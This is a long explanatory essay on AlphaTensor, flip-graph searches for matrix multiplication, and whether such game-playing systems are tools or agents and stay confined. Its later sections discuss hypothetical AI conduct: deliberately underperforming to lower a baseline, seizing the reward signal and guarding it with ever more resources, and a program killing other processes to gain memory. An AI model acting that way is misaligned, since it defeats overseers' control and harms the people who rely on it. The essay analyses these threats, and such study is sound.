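AlphaTensor's best-known result is a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. In October 2022, the month AlphaTensor appeared in *Nature*, Kauers and Moosbauer, two mathematicians in Linz, announced that they too had a method with 47 multiplications, found without machine learning. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) explains how they found it.

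They start with a complete, correct method, such as the schoolbook rule, and keep rewriting it. Whenever two of its terms have a list in common, they can make a change called a *flip*:

u ⊗ v ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ w′ = u ⊗ (v + v′) ⊗ w + u ⊗ v′ ⊗ (w′ − w)

In the 2 × 2 schoolbook rule, for example, the product a1b1 is added to c1 and a1b2 to c2. A flip replaces the first product with a1(b1 + b2). This adds an unwanted a1b2 to c1, which the new method removes by subtracting the second product. Both methods use two multiplications and give the same answer.

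A flip alone does not save a multiplication, but after many flips two terms may happen to share two lists instead of one. If they have the same u and v, they use the same product, so the method can calculate it once and save a multiplication. This step is called a *reduction*. For 2 × 2 matrices, a path of eight steps leads from the schoolbook rule to Strassen's method.

The search makes random flips and takes any reduction it finds. Kauers and Moosbauer's program can make 100 million steps in minutes and uses almost no memory. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95% of walks limited to 10 million steps reached 23 multiplications, the fewest known. For larger matrices, the program collected 20,000 methods with a given number of multiplications, then started new walks from them to look for the next reduction.

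Kauers and Moosbauer's search, starting from the schoolbook rule, at least matched the best known results for every size up to 5 except 5 × 5. It found more than 100,000 methods for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications modulo 2, and a method for 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 with 60, three fewer than AlphaTensor's. For 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, its best method used 97 multiplications, one more than AlphaTensor's. When Kauers and Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication method instead, they found one with 95 within seconds.

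The random walk differs from AlphaTensor in the game as well as the player. In TensorGame, the player has no working algorithm until the last move clears the cube. A weak player never gets that far, so AlphaTensor needed demonstrations. In the flip game, every position is a working algorithm, and even random moves make progress. The success of the random walk is therefore evidence that the formulation matters, though not evidence for AlphaTensor's particular formulation.

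The flip game works less well when there are many coefficients to choose from, because terms are then less likely to share a list. Kauers and Moosbauer therefore searched modulo 2 and then tried to convert the results to ordinary numbers. The conversion corrects the coefficients so that the method works modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on, until one can read off ordinary fractions or whole numbers. None of the 47-multiplication methods could be corrected to work even modulo 4.

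### The records in 2026

The number system matters when comparing records. A method with whole-number coefficients works in any number system, but one with halves works for ordinary numbers and not modulo 2, where 2 equals 0 and so can't be divided by.

| Product | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Random walks, 2022 | Best known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4, ordinary arithmetic | 49 | 49 | 48 |
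| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5, modulo 2 | 63 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5, modulo 2 | 76 | 76 | 73 |
| 5 × 5, modulo 2 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| 5 × 5, ordinary arithmetic | 98 | 97 | 93 |

A later version of the random walk, which uses the symmetries of matrix multiplication to shrink the search, reduced the number of multiplications to 93 for 5 × 5 matrices and 153 for 6 × 6. The 4 × 4 case modulo 2 is the only one in the table where AlphaTensor still shares the record.

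The amount of computing needed has stayed low. Perminov (2026), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*, describes an open-source flip program that improved 79 records for sizes up to 16. Perminov ran it on a laptop and a 20-core workstation, with some help from a 96-core university cluster. On the workstation, it typically found between one and five improvements a day. One of the improved schemes multiplies a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 10 matrix with 115 multiplications, which gives a slightly better exponent than Strassen's (2.805 against 2.807). By comparison, AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 TPU cores while 1,600 copies of the player produced games.

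Three months later, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) improved 207 records with a laptop and a desktop computer, in runs of several days to two weeks. Only about a tenth of these came directly from the random walk. Most came from other mathematicians' technique for combining small methods into large ones. For example, combining a 20-multiplication method for multiplying a 2 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 4 matrix with a 14-multiplication method for 2 × 4 by 4 × 2 ordinarily takes 20 × 14 = 280 multiplications. But if two of the 20 products use the same sum of entries from the first matrix, we can handle the pair as one larger product, which takes 26 multiplications instead of 28. Four such pairs reduce the total to 272.

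The shortest methods are often not the best building blocks for larger ones. The shortest known method for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 13 matrix uses 117 multiplications, but Perminov set several records for larger matrices with one that uses 123, because more of its products share a sum. Under TensorGame's reward of −1 per move, that method would score six points lower. Training a player to find the shortest solution at each size therefore doesn't reward it for finding a longer one that makes a better building block.

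### An algorithm that AlphaTensor's rules excluded

The 4 × 4 record in ordinary arithmetic shows more directly how a formulation can rule out a good answer. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, found a method with 48 multiplications. Its coefficients are complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. AlphaTensor could not have found this method because, in ordinary arithmetic, it could only use the coefficients −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

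The complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) uses a change of basis to turn every coefficient into an ordinary fraction while keeping the 48 multiplications. It does the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication method for multiplying 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 matrices. The new 4 × 4 method still requires division by 2, and AlphaTensor's list of coefficients didn't include halves either.

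AlphaTensor also used changes of basis, which sometimes gave it coefficients outside its list. But to keep the converted algorithms numerically stable, Fawzi and colleagues chose only whole-number changes whose inverses were also whole-number, so a whole-number solution stayed that way after conversion. AlphaTensor therefore could not have produced either of these 48-multiplication methods, however well it played. The rules would have allowed a different 48-multiplication method with only whole numbers, if one exists.

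The short list of coefficients limited the number of possible moves. A 4 × 4 move contains 48 coefficients, so adding just 1/2 and −1/2 to the five allowed values would have multiplied the number of possible moves by about 10 million (7^48 against 5^48). In a side experiment on much smaller tensors, AlphaTensor found the known best solutions with 51 allowed coefficients, most of them expressions containing a variable that shrinks to zero. The team had to decide in advance which coefficients were worth the extra difficulty, and for 4 × 4 matrices it left out the ones that would have helped.

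The coefficient list doesn't explain every record that AlphaTensor missed, because in some cases the rules allowed a better method and the learned player failed to find it. Modulo 2, the only possible coefficients are 0 and 1, and the list includes both. The 93-multiplication method for 5 × 5 matrices is therefore a legal game of 93 moves, well within the limit of 125. The same is true of the 60-multiplication method for multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix.

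The 48-multiplication method has also become more accurate. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, searched its equivalent forms for one with smaller rounding errors. Their first version scored 288 on a measure of this error (lower is better), and the new one scores 148, compared with 144 for Strassen's method used twice. The new version needs more additions than the best earlier one, so the better choice depends on the use.

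### What the learned player added

Representing matrix multiplication as a tensor was clearly not enough for any competent search to succeed. Mathematicians had used the tensor for decades, yet the record of 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2 stood from 1969 to 2022. Fawzi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method for decomposing tensors could handle the 4 × 4 case at all.

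The reading is more convincing if the formulation includes the choice of moves. Kauers and Moosbauer got from the schoolbook rule to 47 multiplications without using any of AlphaTensor's solutions. Knowing that 47 was possible may have encouraged them to keep looking, but their program didn't use that knowledge to choose its flips. The flips are simple algebra and need no special chips, so somebody could probably have found the method years earlier if they had thought of searching this way.

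The other reading is that learned guidance achieved results that nothing else could at the time. This was true of the 47-multiplication method, if only for a few days. AlphaTensor's advantage lasted longer in multiplying 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, where the random walk needed AlphaTensor's solution to find a better one. A learned player could also make progress before anyone had thought of a better set of moves. This is very useful in a new problem, because people don't know beforehand which formulation will make the search easy.

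For video compression, there is strong evidence that the formulation mattered. MuZero went from using 4.72% fewer bits than libvpx to using 256% more when Mandhane and colleagues replaced the contest against its past results with a weighted penalty for bits. Even allowing for imperfect tuning, this effect is much larger than that of any change to AlphaTensor's network in the ablations.

Video compression, however, needs more than a good scoring rule. The trained network is the product, and it has to choose settings for each new clip in much less time than the encoding takes. A random walk that tries thousands of variations could replace AlphaTensor but would be far too slow for this job.

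## By which tests are these systems tools, and by which are they agents?

AlphaTensor produces a list of terms, which has no effect outside the computer until somebody decides to use it. MuZero-RC produces a network that goes on setting compression levels by itself. People have long disputed whether AI should give people answers or act for them, mostly with far more capable systems in mind. We can still draw tests for these three systems from their arguments, because the games specify exactly what each player can do.

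### Showing a plan or carrying it out

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012) sets out the case for tools. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected to its assumption that such an AI would have to be an agent. His counterexample is Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

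Karnofsky describes tools and agents as two-step programs that share the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the two steps, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all existing software, including chess programs.

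Under this argument, a tool can search as hard as its computer allows, because a fixed routine that prints scores has no reason to deceive anyone. A tool also lets people learn by experiment. Karnofsky proposed, in a comment on a reply from the institute, having a powerful planner print its plan and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, carry them out by other means, and automate more only after repeated success.

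AlphaTensor and AlphaDev fit this description closely. They search and then output a list of terms or instructions, and people rewrote AlphaDev's list in C++ before anyone ran it in a library. MuZero-RC executes its choices. It could only partly work as a tool, because each of a clip's 150 QPs depends on how many bits the earlier frames used, so it can't list them for approval beforehand. A person could still watch the finished video before publishing it. MuZero-RC therefore looks like an agent if we count each QP as its output, but more like a tool if we count the whole video.

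### When advice is an action

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) that "show the user a plan" is easy to say but very hard to turn into a safe program. No planner can check every possible plan for a hard problem, so its answer depends partly on which plans its search finds easily. A person then has to judge that answer, but the full reason for even one move by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted.

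Rewarding the planner for explanations that people understand is the obvious remedy, but it makes the planner's score depend on what happens in their minds. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction is accurate and the treatment costs nothing. A powerful enough planner whose score depends on how people respond can do harm through its advice alone.

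K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, accepts that advice can manipulate but thinks that scoring the adviser correctly avoids this. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) distinguishes advice optimised for results from advice optimised for results *if the client follows it*. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and the client has a 30% chance of accepting it, while plan B is worth 6 and has a 90% chance. The expected value is 3 for A and 5.4 for B, so an adviser scored on results recommends B. It also gains from anything that makes the client more likely to say yes. An adviser scored on the value of a plan once accepted recommends A and gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems whose advice is merely appealing.

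The scores of AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are safe by this standard, because neither changes if a mathematician doubts the result or LLVM's reviewers reject the code.

Yudkowsky's worry about answers that people must take on faith applies more to some of these systems than to others. Nobody needs to understand why AlphaTensor chose its 47 terms, since subtracting them proves that they work. AlphaDev's number decoder, VarInt, passed 80 tests, which is weaker evidence. MuZero-RC has no proof, only good average results on test clips. But the disease example needs a planner that can predict how people will react, and none of the three systems receives any information about people. Chenjie Gu blamed MuZero's trouble with slideshows on this lack of information.

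### Why people stop checking

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to ask before acting because most software seemed to. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking, but people notice only the programs that consult them. For example, a computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix without asking, because a person's approval would take too long or add too little.

The essayist Gwern Branwen begins the argument of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with economics. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, making the program infinitely fast will only double the speed of decisions. A supervisor may also make the decisions worse. In chess contests where people teamed up with programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, more and more wins came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, some as trivial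 as clicking on the wrong square.

Video compression fits this argument closely. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each frame would need 25 minutes to check the QPs for a five-second clip, and would have no good reason to prefer a QP of 90 to one of 94. Branwen's essay also lists YouTube's codec settings among the places where Google's Jeff Dean thought reinforcement learning belonged.

Branwen also argues that a system that chooses its own actions can collect the data it most needs to learn from, which a system with a fixed dataset cannot do. A large collection of random Go positions, for example, would contain very little good play, but a player that keeps improving increasingly reaches the positions that matter. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by not acting. Branwen concludes that agents will beat tools even at answering questions.

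AlphaTensor's results support the claim that systems learn better when they choose their own actions, since it did much better with its own games than with demonstrations alone. However, its actions in those games were subtractions from an array of numbers. Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of an input to process, and in that sense nearly every modern neural network is an agent. The argument is a good reason to let systems choose while they learn, but a much weaker reason to let them act outside the computer afterward.

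Branwen also doubts that Google Maps is as passive as Karnofsky supposed. Huge numbers of drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse. AlphaDev's sorting routines are a similar case on a smaller scale. People reviewed the code once, and computers have since run it an enormous number of times without anyone approving each output. That isn't enough to make the routines agents, because every other sorting routine runs the same way.

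Drexler agrees that competition will push people to hand over decisions, but only where speed matters most, as in missile guidance or financial trading. Strategic decisions usually leave people time to choose from a list of options, and an AI that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. The video controller shows this division of labour, since it sets the QPs, while engineers decided whether to use it on YouTube and added rules when it handled slideshows badly.

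### Tasks that end

Much of the fear of advanced AI rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. In his main argument, Drexler points out that this requires a goal concerned with the future. A translation program's task ends once it has produced the translation. The program could draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry and still have no use for more computers next week. Training that rewards efficiency would tend to remove any effort spent on getting them. Drexler therefore expects very capable AI to be possible as a collection of services, each with a bounded task.

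A task can have a narrow subject and still have no bound on the resources it could use. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. A limit on time and resources prevents this. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes a related danger in planners, that the best plan may be to put the AI to work because the AI is itself one of its owner's most useful resources. AlphaTensor can't propose such a plan, because each of its moves only chooses three lists of numbers, and it gets at most 125 moves.

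All three games end, and no reward arrives afterwards. MuZero-RC is the least obvious case, because its past results on a clip set the standard for its next attempt. A player trained on its total over many attempts might have a reason to do badly on purpose sometimes, because a poor result lowers the average that later attempts have to beat. Mandhane and colleagues remove this reason by calculating the return separately for each attempt, so the player gets no credit later for holding back now.

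Ending each episode is a safeguard, but it doesn't make every use of reinforcement learning safe. Drexler himself gives the counterexample of a system with full internet access and a reward for moving money into certain accounts. Such a system might discover that crashing a power grid earns a high reward.

### What if the moves had different effects?

The tests so far depend on what a system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects, provided it had some way to learn of the difference. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

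Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse gets to the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70  
going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

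If the ice gets so bad that the mouse reaches its chosen side only a quarter of the time, going left gives it the better chance of getting the cheese, and with enough practice on the new ice it will go left. The same method identifies the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, changes in the ice would stop affecting its choice. This shows that the mouse wants the cheese and that its position is only a means of getting it.

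A thermostat fails this test, although it reacts to temperature. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because its parameters no longer change.

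MuZero-RC is much like the thermostat. Suppose an engineer reversed the QP scale, so that a high QP gave fine rounding and used more bits. When the budget ran low, the trained network would presumably still choose higher QPs and run out of bits even sooner. If the engineer retrained it on the altered encoder, it would learn to choose lower QPs instead.

Fawzi and colleagues came close to running this test on AlphaTensor when they rewarded it for finding fast algorithms for each of two chips. Training adapted to each chip, but the finished algorithms could not adapt and lost much of their advantage when run on the other chip.

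Search complicates the result for players that still use it. AlphaDev's search runs each instruction to find its effect on the registers. If someone changed what an instruction did, the search would get the new results immediately and might choose differently before any retraining, though a network trained on the old rules would guide it poorly. Changing only the speed of the instructions would make no difference, because AlphaDev uses the network's predicted timings during the search. MuZero's search uses a learned model throughout, so it would keep predicting the old effects until somebody retrained the model.

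One could object that changing the rules inside AlphaDev's search rebuilds the player rather than informing it of a change. Whether it does depends on where the player ends and its environment begins. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since what their method identifies as a decision or a goal varies with the variables the modeller includes. The test is precise once somebody has drawn the boundary, but it can't be used to decide where the boundary goes.

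### The tests disagree

These are the results for AlphaTensor and AlphaDev as they play, and for the video controller as Mandhane and colleagues evaluated it:

| Test | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it search when used? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it act without a person approving each output? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it react to a changing environment? | No | No | Yes |
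| Does it pursue anything after the episode ends? | No | No | No |
| Would the finished network adapt if its moves had different effects? | No | No | No |
| Would the training process adapt? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers need qualifying. AlphaTensor's array and AlphaDev's registers change during a game, but only through the player's moves, and the rules determine exactly how. The video controller receives outside information after every frame, when the encoder reports how many bits it used and the quality of the result. The "No" for approval refers to the programs and algorithms that come out of the game. During the game, AlphaDev's scorer ran newly written code on real processors without anyone reading it first.

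The top row is hard to reconcile with the view that planning makes a system an agent. People inspect the results of the two systems that search intensively, while the video controller, whose decisions take effect at once, doesn't search at all. A safety rule for systems that look ahead during use would therefore have covered the one that found a new way to multiply matrices, but not the video controller.

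People who want to keep search as the dividing line can reasonably reply that the controller's search took place earlier. Mandhane and colleagues trained the policy network, as in AlphaZero, to match the results of searches, so it learned to produce roughly the same results in one step, a process called *distillation*. A chess player who has memorised the results of long analysis still benefits from the analysis, and it would be strange if a system stopped being an agent because someone had stored its search results to save time. Kenton and colleagues likewise think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

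The reply is convincing about where the controller's skill came from, but it makes search a poor test for telling agents from tools. AlphaDev's 17-instruction sorting program is also the stored result of a search, and nobody would call it an agent. Excluding it requires a further distinction: the controller makes choices in situations it has never met, whereas the sorting program follows the same steps every time. That distinction is sensible, but it concerns what the system does when used, and it would apply equally to a controller that had learned by trial and error without looking ahead.

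Distillation is also imperfect, because a network that has learned from other clips can miss something that a search on this clip would find. Engineers with enough computing power could switch the controller's search back on, and its QP choices would probably improve, but still nobody would review them.

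## Do these systems stay confined because people write the game?

None of the three systems has done anything except play its game. There is a good argument that the rules keep them confined, but it depends on what the rules contain, and the same rules would work just as well if a program, rather than people, had written them.

### More computing power, same game

If AlphaZero played Go on a computer a billion times faster than any that exists, would it eventually try to take over other computers to play even better?

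The way an AlphaZero-style Go program searches is a strong reason to think it wouldn't try to influence its operators. Every line of play it considers is a series of Go positions, and a move can only change the board. Suppose an odd-looking move would fascinate the operators so much that they bought the program more hardware. The search doesn't include the operators, so it would find only a weaker position and score the move badly. Faster hardware brings the program closer to the best play from the current position but doesn't change what the best play is.

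The argument is even simpler for AlphaTensor. Its main input is a cube of 25 × 25 × 25 cells, or 15,625 numbers, none of which describes chips, engineers or electricity costs. It is hard to see how training could give the network a hidden aim concerning the outside world, since the network has only ever received arrays of numbers and the results of subtracting from them.

MuZero learns its own model of the game, so people can't identify exact rules in its search. But it learns that model only from the game's observations, moves and rewards. We can safely predict that a trained MuZero playing chess will make chess moves that tend to win, even though we can't predict which ones. For safety, knowing the range of goals a system might pursue matters more than knowing its next move.

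The argument applies only if somebody can describe the whole problem. That is possible for chess and TensorGame, but not for a task such as "produce as many diamonds as possible", because no list of states and moves covers everything that affects the supply of diamonds. A system for that task would have to learn about the world, so the argument would no longer apply.

### Four boundaries

"Confined" covers four separate conditions. A system may be limited in what it observes, in what it can do, in what its look-ahead simulates, and in what its score depends on. This is how the games compare:

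| | AlphaTensor, scored by multiplications | AlphaTensor, scored by speed | AlphaDev, scored by speed | MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Array, recent moves, move count | Array and all earlier moves | Program, registers, memory | Video statistics, encoder's results |
| Can do | Subtract a term | Subtract a term | Add an instruction, which a processor runs | Set one QP per frame |
| Simulates | Exact subtraction | Exact subtraction, predicted speed | Effects of instructions, predicted speed | Learned summaries of the encoding |
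| Score depends on | Moves used, array left over | The same, plus time on a GPU or TPU | Test results, time on real processors | PSNR and bitrate against past results |

Only the version of AlphaTensor that counts multiplications plays a game defined entirely by arithmetic. In principle, a person could play the same game on paper and get the same score.

Fawzi and colleagues connected the speed version to the physical world just by adding a reward that depends on a compiler, a chip and anything else affecting the chip at the time. AlphaDev's game has a similar connection, because Mankowitz and colleagues timed its programs with a processor counter that records clock cycles. They expected interference from cache misses (waits for data that isn't close at hand) and from other programs interrupting the test.

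AlphaDev's moves can also do more than AlphaTensor's, because a processor runs the code it writes. This is safe because the game limits which instructions AlphaDev can use. Processors also have instructions that call the operating system to open a file or send data over a network, and allowing those would make the game very different, even with the same reward.

MuZero-RC's score involves no timing. A program calculates PSNR and bitrate from the encoded video. The videos are recordings of the world, and after training, the controller's choices reach viewers. But a viewer who stops watching because a slideshow looks bad has no effect on the controller's score, so training can't teach it to influence viewers.

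### When the search itself has side effects

Every search uses electricity and memory and produces heat. These effects don't weaken the argument as long as they don't change the score, but in some programs they could change it.

Suppose a chess program's search tree can grow without limit. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system usually shuts down a program to free some, and it doesn't always choose the one that caused the shortage. If it shuts down a different program, the chess program can build a larger tree and play better from then on. The chess program wins more of these games, so training raises the value its network assigns to the positions that led up to the shutdown, which are probably complicated ones with many possible moves. After enough training, the network might favour such positions early in a game. The chess program would then be getting rid of other programs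 to free their memory, without representing that those programs exist.

Every line of play in this story consists of ordinary chess positions, so the argument from look-ahead is incomplete. The search relies on a value network that learns from the results of real games. Anything that regularly changes those results can influence the network, whether or not it is part of the rules.

This is a possibility, not something AlphaZero is reported to have done. The benefit might well be lost in the noise of its value estimates, and the effect would be more likely in a program whose network directly controls how the tree grows. Something similar has happened in a simpler setting, where programs evolved to play noughts and crosses on an unlimited board learned to make the board so large that their opponents crashed trying to store it.

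A fixed amount of search prevents the problem. AlphaTensor simulates 800 lines before each move and considers 32 moves at each new state, so it adds at most 25,600 candidate moves to its tree. Even if the operating system shut down another program, AlphaTensor would still simulate 800 lines and play no better. This limit is part of the program that plays TensorGame, not the game's rules, so reading the rules alone wouldn't reveal whether the system was confined.

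### Circuits that used more than their designers described

A score that depends on a physical measurement can reward effects that nobody anticipated. The clearest examples come from electronics experiments of the 1990s, which used simulated evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A program made random changes to a set of circuits, tested each circuit on real hardware and bred the next generation from the best.

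Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The experiment used 100 logic cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The score was essentially the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted within nanoseconds while the tones' cycles lasted up to a millisecond. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

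Thompson found that only 32 of this circuit's cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. The output of one cell led nowhere, yet fixing it at a constant value badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit worked over the 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution, but made mistakes when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or a cool evening breeze brought it down to 23.5°C. When Thompson moved the circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

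*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator.

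Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They were using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, then amplifying them. The signal was stable enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to be scored as the circuit's own oscillation. Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, or stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell had foreseen interference from the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, which the score excluded by giving no credit for frequencies below 60 Hz, but nobody had foreseen interference from the computers.

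People wrote these games in full, choosing the components, the permitted changes and the scoring formula, but the circuits still used things outside the description. Bird and Layzell give three conditions for this to happen: the system is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of outside influence. They argue that it's practically impossible in a simulation, because the experimenter has to program every way the surroundings can affect the system. Their paper is strong evidence that physical scoring can break confinement and that systems stay confined in games made only of calculations.

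AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are in between when their score includes speed. Timing depends on physical hardware, but the parts have fixed functions. Subtracting a term always gives the same array, and an instruction to copy a number copies it at any normal temperature. More importantly, AlphaTensor gets no speed reward until it reaches the zero tensor, which proves the algorithm correct, so physical effects can influence only which correct algorithm scores best. Exhaustive tests give AlphaDev's sorting programs the same protection. The number decoder VarInt has less, because a program could owe some of its speed to mishandling untested inputs.

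An algorithm could still earn a speed reward it didn't deserve. The baseline ran straight after each new algorithm, so an algorithm that heated the chip enough to lower its clock speed would slow down the baseline and raise its own reward. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a player could in principle benefit from it without any concept of heat.

Repeating the test under different conditions makes such accidents less useful. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on every chip would survive. For the final comparison of AlphaDev's programs, Mankowitz and colleagues spread the timing over 100 machines to reduce noise, which also made it unlikely that one machine's peculiarities would decide the result.

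### Could a player learn where its reward comes from?

The circuits exploited physics by accident. A more worrying possibility is that a system works out how it receives its reward and takes control of that process. Russell (2017), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued in conference slides that the reward in a real problem comes from the environment, so a reinforcement learner has a reason to hijack whatever generates it. He proposed treating a reward as information from a person about what the person wants, so that hijacking the signal would only destroy information the system needs.

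*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) develops the argument using an idealised, very capable agent. If people send the agent a large reward whenever they like the state of the world, it can explain its past rewards as the result of improving the world or of the reward signal arriving. Nothing it observes can rule out the second explanation, because every reward it has received came with a signal.

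The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates this with an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent might try gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera. If that works, the agent has reason to stop anyone from removing the photograph, and to use ever more energy and resources to protect the camera against ever less likely threats.

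Could AlphaTensor do anything similar? Its rewards also fit two explanations: one is that it should clear the cube in few moves, and the other is that a certain memory cell in a computer should hold a high number. The two have agreed in every game it has played. However, the argument that a capable agent would act on this ambiguity needs six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* examines one by one. None of them describes the three systems:

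| Assumption about the agent | Why it fails here |
|---|---|
| It forms theories about unknown surroundings at least as well as a person | The players have exact rules, or a model that predicts only the game |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more | Fixed formulas and random sampling decide what to explore |
| It has no strong bias against the idea that the reward signal is the real goal | The game is all it has ever observed |
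| It can cheaply test that idea | No legal move is designed to reach the reward except through play |
| It has such varied actions that anything we can't rule out is probably possible | The rules allow a short list of actions |
| It can outwit people in a contest, if winning is possible | The game contains no contest with people |

Most of these failures come from the game, not the players' limited ability, so a better player wouldn't necessarily avoid them. Cohen concedes the point about bias for a system that has only seen chess boards. The theory that the world is a chess board with rewards for winning is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer simulating chess, and a memory cell recording the wins. The same is true of the theory that the world is an array of numbers.

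The protection is weaker when the game uses measured running times. A far more capable learner in AlphaDev's place could compare those times and infer that its programs were sharing machines with other programs. The arrays in AlphaTensor's original game contain no such clues.

Cohen also explains when a system has to reason about its reward. To do well in a series of unfamiliar video games, each played 50 times, a system must use the first few rewards in each game to infer what counts as success. The three systems never face this problem, because the scoring rule stays the same from one game to the next. MuZero-RC comes closest, since it has to estimate a standard that changes as it improves, but the estimate is one number for a clip and a budget, which is much simpler than a theory about computers.

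Even a system that understood its reward might not want to take control of it. A person playing a video game can know which file stores the high score and not want to edit it. Cohen replies that a system that gets very good at earning rewards in many different settings must be deliberately pursuing them, and would notice that interfering with the reward signal also works. That is plausible for a system trained on many kinds of tasks, but it doesn't settle what such a system would value. The dispute doesn't apply to AlphaTensor, which doesn't understand its reward and has no move that could interfere with it.

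### Does it matter who writes the rules?

Confinement does not require a human to write the game. If a program had written TensorGame with the same states, moves, rewards and move limit, AlphaTensor would train in the same way and find the same kinds of algorithms. Its behaviour depends on the rules and the software that runs them, regardless of who or what wrote the rules.

Programs already wrote parts of AlphaTensor's game. One generated the 100,000 changes of basis that gave AlphaTensor different starting boards, and another made the 5 million practice tensors. People had written the recipes, but nobody looked through all 5 million tensors before the network trained on them. Nobody needed to, because the recipe could only produce arrays of numbers. Fawzi and colleagues suggest also having AlphaTensor search for the list of allowed coefficients. Changing a 2 to a 1/2 in that list would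 affect the records but give AlphaTensor no new way to act on the outside world.

The program that writes a game may be much less confined than the program that plays it. Cohen points out that AlphaTensor's small world was useful because people saw that solutions found there would have value outside it. A very advanced AI could find such problems better than people can, but it would need to know a great deal about the real world. It would decide which games to set up and what to do with the results. We could not judge the safety of a system that chose to run AlphaTensor by checking that AlphaTensor can only subtract arrays.

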